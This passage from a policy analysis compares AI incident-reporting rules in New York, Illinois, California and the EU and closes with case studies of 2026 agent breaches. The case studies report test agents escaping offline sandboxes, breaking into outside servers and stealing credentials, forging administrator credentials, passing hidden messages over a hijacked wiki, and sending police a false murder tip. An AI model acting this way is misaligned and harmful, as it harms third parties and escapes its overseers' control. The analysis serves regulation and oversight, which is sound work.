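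DIGIT's power to require reports of near misses is less clear. The office can't change the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, but it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would make models safer or developers more transparent. A separate duty to report near misses arguably fits that description. A developer that disagreed could challenge the regulation in court.

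DIGIT may pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The public can't obtain either through a freedom-of-information request. Both New York and California can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard, but only New York requires those developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report, which goes to DIGIT when the original is filed.

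Beginning January 1, 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. DIGIT can also use the report to recommend changes to the act.

### Registration and fees

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

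This is closer to a business registration than a license, since the statute lists no grounds on which DIGIT could refuse a statement. It also doesn't require companies to list their models, training runs or computing clusters. DIGIT can require more information on its form, but for now officials will learn who the developers are but little about what they are building.

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company in this group. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a missing document and up to $3 million for later violations. As in California, only large developers face fines for failing to report an incident.

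Large developers also pay the office's costs in proportional shares. The state budget provides $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If eight companies split that amount equally, each would pay $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. A company can't avoid this charge by staying off the register, because the penalty for not filing includes any share it owes.

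### Preparations for January 2027

In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The registration portal opened on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

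National Law Review's guide, published after November 17, describes guidance on quarterly summaries, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by April 30. The guide mentions no draft regulation. Unless DIGIT issues rules quickly, developers will begin with the statute, the portal and this guidance, and will have to decide for themselves what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

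Two other bodies may help the small office. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law on November 17. A new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its tests could find weaknesses that no company has reported, though the RAISE Act itself doesn't require developers to give the center access to unreleased models.

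### Open models and deployed agents

In October 2026 Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argued that the RAISE Act covers too small a part of the AI industry. Compute thresholds identify models that are expensive to train, but an agent's danger also depends on what it is allowed to do, so they would rather judge risk by autonomy, setting and access to tools.

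They also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on machines the original developer can't observe. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device, and let it adapt its strategy as it spread.

If such a worm used a model trained with less than the RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 operations and shut down the dialysis clinic's server, the Act wouldn't require anyone to report it, because neither the model's developer nor whoever released the worm would be a frontier developer. The clinic could send a report as a member of the public, but the incident wouldn't meet the Act's definition, which covers only frontier models. If the model were above the threshold, its developer would have to report the attack but might never learn of it.

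Matias and Zhang propose spreading the duty to report along the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the organization that uses it. They also want common standards for reports and cheaper ways to file them. Their summary of the RAISE Act links to the earlier print of the bill and mentions regular audits, which the final law doesn't require. This doesn't weaken the criticism, because the final law still uses a compute threshold.

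Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, so the proposed duty to report, which falls on everyone who uses one, would apply to small businesses that can't tell a model failure from a typing mistake. It would also send DIGIT far more reports than a new office could read. A compromise would be to require reports only from organizations that let agents control something important, such as hospital systems or payments. This would cover a clinic but not a bakery that uses an agent to order flour.

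### Illinois's incident reports

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. The statute itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, sets the same scale for a catastrophe as those two laws. Illinois has therefore probably also adopted the narrow definition of an incident, including its gap in covering stolen weights.

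Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a page from the bill's sponsor. The Attorney General, who can sue developers, therefore doesn't have to wait for the agency to pass the report on. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the 24-hour report goes to the police or a public safety authority.

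| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning of the incident |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
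| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent compliance audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

### What an auditor can find

The audit is Illinois's main addition. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it complies with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report. The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping the results, as summarized in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

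New York had also considered audits. Under the earlier version of the RAISE Act, an auditor would have received unredacted materials, listed any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had real authority. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report.

An auditor can look at events that the developer decided not to report. Suppose the developer's lawyers conclude that the dialysis patient fell ill because the clinic had no backup schedule, not because of the developer's agent. They file nothing, and the state has no reason to ask. An auditor who checks compliance with the duty to report can read the lawyers' memo and disagree with it. If the developer did report, but late, the auditor can compare the filing date with staff messages that show when employees first suspected the agent.

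Audits can also find broken safeguards before anything goes wrong. A developer's framework might promise that a person will review every monitoring alert within a day. An auditor could pull 200 alerts from the past year and find that nobody opened 60 of them. The company would have broken its own framework, even if all 60 were harmless. Staff could not have put this in an incident report, because they didn't know what the unread alerts contained.

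This also makes an absence of reports easier to interpret, because an auditor who has read the company's internal incident log can often tell whether there was anything to report.

An audit can't replace a prompt report, though, because a yearly check may find an attack months after the clinic has repaired its server. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. And a compliance audit measures a developer against the law and the developer's own framework, so one with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

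The narrow definition of an incident also limits auditors. If an auditor discovers that someone copied a model's weights but no injury resulted, the auditor probably can't call the company's silence a violation of the reporting duty. The theft might still appear in the audit report if it exposed a breach of the company's security promises. Illinois could then learn about an event that the developer had no duty to report as an incident, though perhaps a year late and with the details redacted from the public version.

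## The European Union's incident reports and compute notices

California and New York use training compute only to decide which developers their laws cover, but the European Union's AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model's training compute passes, or is going to pass, a set amount. The developer must also report serious incidents involving such a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

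Both duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The two duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, the act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. According to Recital 111, the total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. (Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no duties.)

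A developer can contest the presumption when it sends its notice by arguing that unusual features keep its model from posing systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these articles. This partly answers Matias and Zhang's objection to compute thresholds. But the Commission has to find such a model itself, because nobody has a duty to announce it.

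### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to give notice after the model passes the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 explains the second trigger by noting that developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before its training ends. Early notice matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download them.

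The second trigger can make the notice due much earlier. The cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example needs about 35 days for a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day. If the two weeks started only then, the notice could arrive on day 17, with the run about half finished. But suppose the company settles its plan on June 1 and will start training on September 1. It already knows on June 1 that the model will cross the threshold, so its notice is due by June 15, eleven weeks before training begins.

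A company could claim that its plans were still uncertain in June. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, limit this excuse by expecting developers to estimate the total before they start the main training run. They describe two methods. One is the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, applied to the planned model and training data. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

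Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Each chip in the earlier example sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which would be 40% utilization if its peak speed were 10^15.

Under the guidelines, a developer may estimate compute with any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. It could therefore estimate 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith, send no notice, and end up with a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. It would then have two weeks to send the notice, starting from the day the actual total crossed the threshold.

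The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval and can keep training while officials read the notice. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to name the data center, although that would help officials check the compute figure against a cloud provider's records.

The Commission has limited ability to check such figures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

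### Models that another company modifies

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become responsible for the result. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the original model poses systemic risk and the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute it took, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. So a company that spends 10^25 FLOP on modifying this model takes on the provider's duties only if it doesn't know the original model's compute.

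A rule based on compute also misses changes that matter for safety but take little compute. Fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so someone who did this to an open-weight model would stay far below either limit.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

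- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American state definitions. It covers a single patient becoming seriously ill, even if the model never escaped anyone's control. It also plainly covers the $900 million in property damage that California's definition would probably miss. The act doesn't set a number for "serious", and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear on how grave an incident must be before a company has to report it.

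The definition is still based on harm, so it excludes near misses. It has no equivalent of California's category for a model that deceives its developer. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the episode fits none of the European reporting categories cleanly, although it is the kind of early warning a supervisor of AI models would want.

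There is also a mismatch between Article 3(49), which refers to an AI *system*, such as a chatbot or a booking agent, and the reporting duty for general-purpose AI, which concerns the *model* inside it. Commentators have generally applied the definition to models anyway; Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), for example, does so without comment. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page supports that reading, since the recital provides for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident.

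The reporting duty is in Article 55(1)(c), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

### The Code of Practice's deadlines

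The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary document that sets out how a developer can meet the AI Act's safety duties. The act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the code specifies four deadlines for doing so. Press accounts sometimes attribute these deadlines to the act itself. Fortune (2026), for example, placed the 2-day and 15-day limits in Article 55.

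| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer only has to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

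In the clinic example, the developer traces the patient's illness to its agent on March 2. If the harm to health were the only grounds for reporting, the company would have until March 17 to report it, the same date as in California. But the agent also broke into a computer system, and if that counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due by March 7. New York's 72-hour deadline would be two days earlier.

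Under the code's 5-day category, a developer must report a theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt, whereas the American laws require a report only if someone has. The same category applies if a model copies out its own weights. Article 3(49) doesn't include this category, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft of weights with no further consequences is not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

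While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident ends. In the clinic's case, if the company sent its first report on March 7, an update would be due by April 4. If the company and the clinic resolved the matter on April 20, the final report would be due by June 19. The California and New York statutes, by contrast, make later amendments optional.

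### The reporting template

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, which requires the following in the first report, as far as the developer knows it:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
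- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's part in the incident
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

Later reports can add an analysis of the root cause, covering the inputs to the model, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. They can also describe any connected pattern that the developer has found in its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. EU officials may therefore learn about near misses, but only those that the developer connects to an incident serious enough to report.

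This is far more than the date, short description and two other items that California requires. The field for recommendations is especially useful in an emergency. If the agent reached the clinic through a flaw in widely used booking software, the developer could recommend that the AI Office warn other clinics that week.

A developer can complete the form only if it has kept the evidence. In guidance summarized in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission warns that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before the company notices the incident, so developers should track them continuously. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

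According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of Commitment 9, developers should look beyond their own logs by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies clear ways to report problems. This might have helped with the German wiki, since outside researchers found the agents there before any authority did.

### Who signed, and what binds the others

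Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9. Meta didn't sign any of it.

Meta still has to obey Article 55. Signing the code gives a developer a recognized way to show compliance, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may use other appropriate methods. If Meta reported a death after 20 days, it would not have broken any deadline it had accepted. The Commission would have to argue that 20 days was an undue delay, and it could cite the code's 10-day deadline as evidence of what the rest of the industry considers feasible.

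The code doesn't strictly bind its signatories either. If OpenAI filed a report late, it would breach a voluntary commitment, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the act. The difference is probably small in practice, because a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the act.

### Reports on high-risk systems

Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in medicine, hiring and policing. Those reports go to the national authority that supervises products on the market, not directly to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

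One event can fall under both articles. Suppose a hospital ranks emergency patients with a high-risk system built on another company's general-purpose model, and a patient dies because the ranking was wrong. The company that built the ranking system must report to the national authority. If the model caused the error, its developer must report to the AI Office.

Article 73 sets statutory deadlines of 2 days for critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents. The code evidently borrowed these and added a 5-day deadline for cybersecurity. Article 73 also has rules on evidence and on the authority's response, which Article 55 lacks. It forbids the company to alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes before it has informed the authorities, and it gives the authority 7 days to take appropriate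 measures.

For now, Article 73 has little practical effect. Amendments to the act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Regulators can also interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Article 93 lets the Commission require safety measures, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer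 withdraw or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures.

Cal OES has none of these powers. If a developer's report leaves questions unanswered, the AI Office can require a reply and, if necessary, test the model.

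So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler's firm represents developers before EU authorities. One set of requests covered copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", though the act lets the Commission fine a company that fails to answer.

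In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about attacks by their agents. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests for more information, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a Swiss news report based on an interview with her. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the two firms had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

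According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Uuk's newsletter, officials asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. For incidents the companies had already reported, a complete report should have answered some of these questions.

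In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both firms that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a restriction on a model under the new powers.

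The AI Office may have too few staff. It added 38 people for enforcement in the summer, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the office now has about 125 staff in total. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the act, thinks this is nowhere near enough.

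### Models that have not reached the market

It is unclear whether any of these duties apply to a model that its developer is still testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market, meaning first supplies it in the EU. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a similar exclusion in the act's definition of a general-purpose model. The act still covers testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory and does not easily fit an agent that breaks out of one.

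In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes from Article 2(8) that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, likewise argue that current rules don't cover the research, testing or development phase.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the European Commission's position that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was more cautious in The New Indian Express, saying that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. On that view, an agent that escaped from a test and attacked a clinic in Lyon would trigger European duties, but an agent that attacked a clinic in Ohio might not.

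The AI Act's text gives some support to the Commission's view that duties can apply before a model's release. Recital 115 mentions incidents caused by the "development" of a model. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The best argument may be the compute notice in Article 52, which a developer must send to the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold. That can be months before release, so at least one duty must apply before the model reaches the market.

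But Article 52 can equally be read as covering only models that a developer intends to sell. If a developer never releases a model, perhaps because the model attacked someone during testing, the developer can argue that the act never covered it. That would be perverse, since regulators have most reason to ask about the models that developers judge too dangerous to release. Recitals can't override an article, and only a court can settle the question.

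The problem does not arise in some incidents because they involve several models. The Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, but a company can do that without accepting that it was required to.

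According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could avoid part of this dispute by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then accuse the companies of poor precautions and not need to prove that they had to file a report. The companies could still argue that Article 2(8) excludes the research itself.

### What happens after a report

Under the code, the developer investigates its own serious incidents and writes the root cause analysis, and no independent body has to investigate. The AI Office can question that analysis, and Article 92 allows it to appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but a report does not automatically trigger either step. If the clinic's developer blames a user's badly written instruction when the real cause is a flaw in how it trained the agent, the AI Office will find out only if someone there has the time and skill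 to doubt the explanation.

People with other evidence have some ways to reach the office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who had read the agent's training records could therefore correct the developer's account anonymously. There is also a public complaints tool, but it excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, so the clinic could not use it to complain that the developer had failed to report the attack.

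Wei and Heim list what happens after a report among the seven basic choices in designing a reporting system, and the EU has left much of that choice open. Reports go to the authorities, not the public. California and New York will have to publish anonymized summaries of the incidents reported to them or send them to legislators, but neither Article 55 nor the code requires the AI Office to do the same. The AI Office presented an overview of technological developments, including incidents, to the act's Advisory Forum in November 2026, so some information circulates. But if two developers use the same faulty sandbox software and one of them reports an escape, no rule requires the AI Office to warn the other.

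## The agent breaches of 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened during tests. California's and the EU's reporting rules were already in force. Stricter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in many cases, because most of the delay came before the developer knew about the breach.

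### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended them to work without internet access, but the agents got online and searched other companies' systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, on July 9, and agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. They took credentials (passwords and digital keys) and a limited amount of private data.

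Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. One of OpenAI's security alerts went off on July 19, and staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

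That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, and by the next day they had found that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected to the internet. One model copied login details from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

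In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its July search had missed those transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

It did find less serious ones. A State Department official said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's live website in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. On July 18, 2026, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to perform example tasks on random web pages, and the model's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A spam filter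 caught the tip before it reached investigators.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Public authority told | First made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | EU, by September 18 | July 16, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | July 24 | None known | July 30, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic model breaches outside systems | January | August | None known | September, by Anthropic |
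| Anthropic models submit 20 visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | October 8 | By October 9, by the New York Times |
| Anthropic model sends false murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9, by the police |

The EU date is the latest possible one, because GovAI's brief of September 18 mentions OpenAI's notice without dating it. The late-September date for the visa forms comes from a White House statement about several incidents involving government systems, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. It is a fairly safe inference that the statement covers the visa forms.

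The State Department and the Philadelphia police learned about the forms because Anthropic's models had used their websites. Neither supervises AI developers.

### Slow detection and slow reporting

The dates give these delays, with ranges where only the month is known:

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Hugging Face: 1 day at most; EU: 60 days at most |
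| Three organizations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest breach | 3 days, to the organizations |
| January breach | 6 to 8 months | Less than 2 months, to the affected parties |
| Visa applications | About 13 months for the first 19, about 4 months for the last | 1 to 2½ weeks |
| False murder tip | 72 days | 9 days |

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The whole delay was 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, the police would have heard six days earlier. California's 15-day rule would have made no difference, because the police heard nine days after Anthropic learned of the tip.

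Anthropic's staff found all three breaches within a day of starting their review, though transcripts of the April breach had been in the company's records for about three months. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones, but there had been others. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert on AI systems who suspects that leading companies have had still more incidents that they have not detected or disclosed.

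In both OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal and Google's Gemini test in May, the known delay was in reporting. It lasted one month in the first case and nearly two in the second. A reporting deadline could have helped the Australian government, but it would have helped the public in the Gemini case only if the authority receiving the report had then published something. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges a reporting failure.

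OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack describes a problem that is harder to classify. In late May an internal team saw an agent get onto the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents on an internal system. On July 4 heavy use by agents crashed that system, and a security team opened an incident the next day. Those leading the response didn't know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

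Someone at OpenAI therefore knew about part of the problem nearly eight weeks before the July 19 alert. A deadline that starts when "the developer" discovers an incident doesn't specify which employee's knowledge counts. If one engineer's observation is enough, companies have a reason to pass observations quickly to the people who handle reports. If only senior staff count, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

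### Who revealed each case

Only some of these cases were first revealed by the developers. The victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the Gemini case came out after a newspaper asked about it. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

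Relying on victims to report breaches is a poor substitute for a reporting system, because many don't notice them. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organizations, and the two that the company could reach hadn't detected anything. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* describes how the police announced the false tip before Anthropic's own report, but they knew about it only because Anthropic had told them two days earlier. Hugging Face is unusual in having a security team that could catch hundreds of AI agents at work.

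Self-disclosure also left out important details. Anthropic's October report withheld the names of most of the organizations involved, some at their own request, and didn't identify the federal agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the aim was to protect the organizations' systems. That makes sense for a university server with a flaw that attackers could use. It's less clear why the public had to learn from the press and the State Department that a test model had sent forms to the department.

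### The Hugging Face breach under four definitions

California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is the only official result in the comparison below. Everything in the last column is inferred from the wording of each rule and OpenAI's published account. New York's final law isn't in force yet, so its result is also hypothetical.

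| Rule | What it requires | What happened | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York's final law | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm on that scale | No |
| | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
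| | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Agents forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI during a hacking test | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | None reported | No |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face contained the attack | Probably not |
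| | Breach of law that protects fundamental rights | Agents obtained limited private data | Unclear |
| | Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents compromised dozens of servers | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Agents gained full control of a server and took credentials | Yes |
| New York's dropped 2025 text | A listed event, such as autonomous behavior or a critical failure of controls | Both | Yes |
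| | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) | OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" | Probably |

Deception is the only category under which California might have required a report. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, but a forged credential fools a computer, and it's debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The messages between agents are also weak evidence of deception, since an internal team had seen some of them in May. Even if this was deception, OpenAI would have had to judge whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of its law, and there is good reason to change a law that allows that reading.

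Under the EU's code, OpenAI's first report was due by July 25, five days after it became aware of its models' role. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the date of the notice isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time. The dispute over unreleased models also matters because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model already on sale, played the smaller part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. A regulator could try to base a case on Sol alone, but that case would leave out the larger part of the incident.

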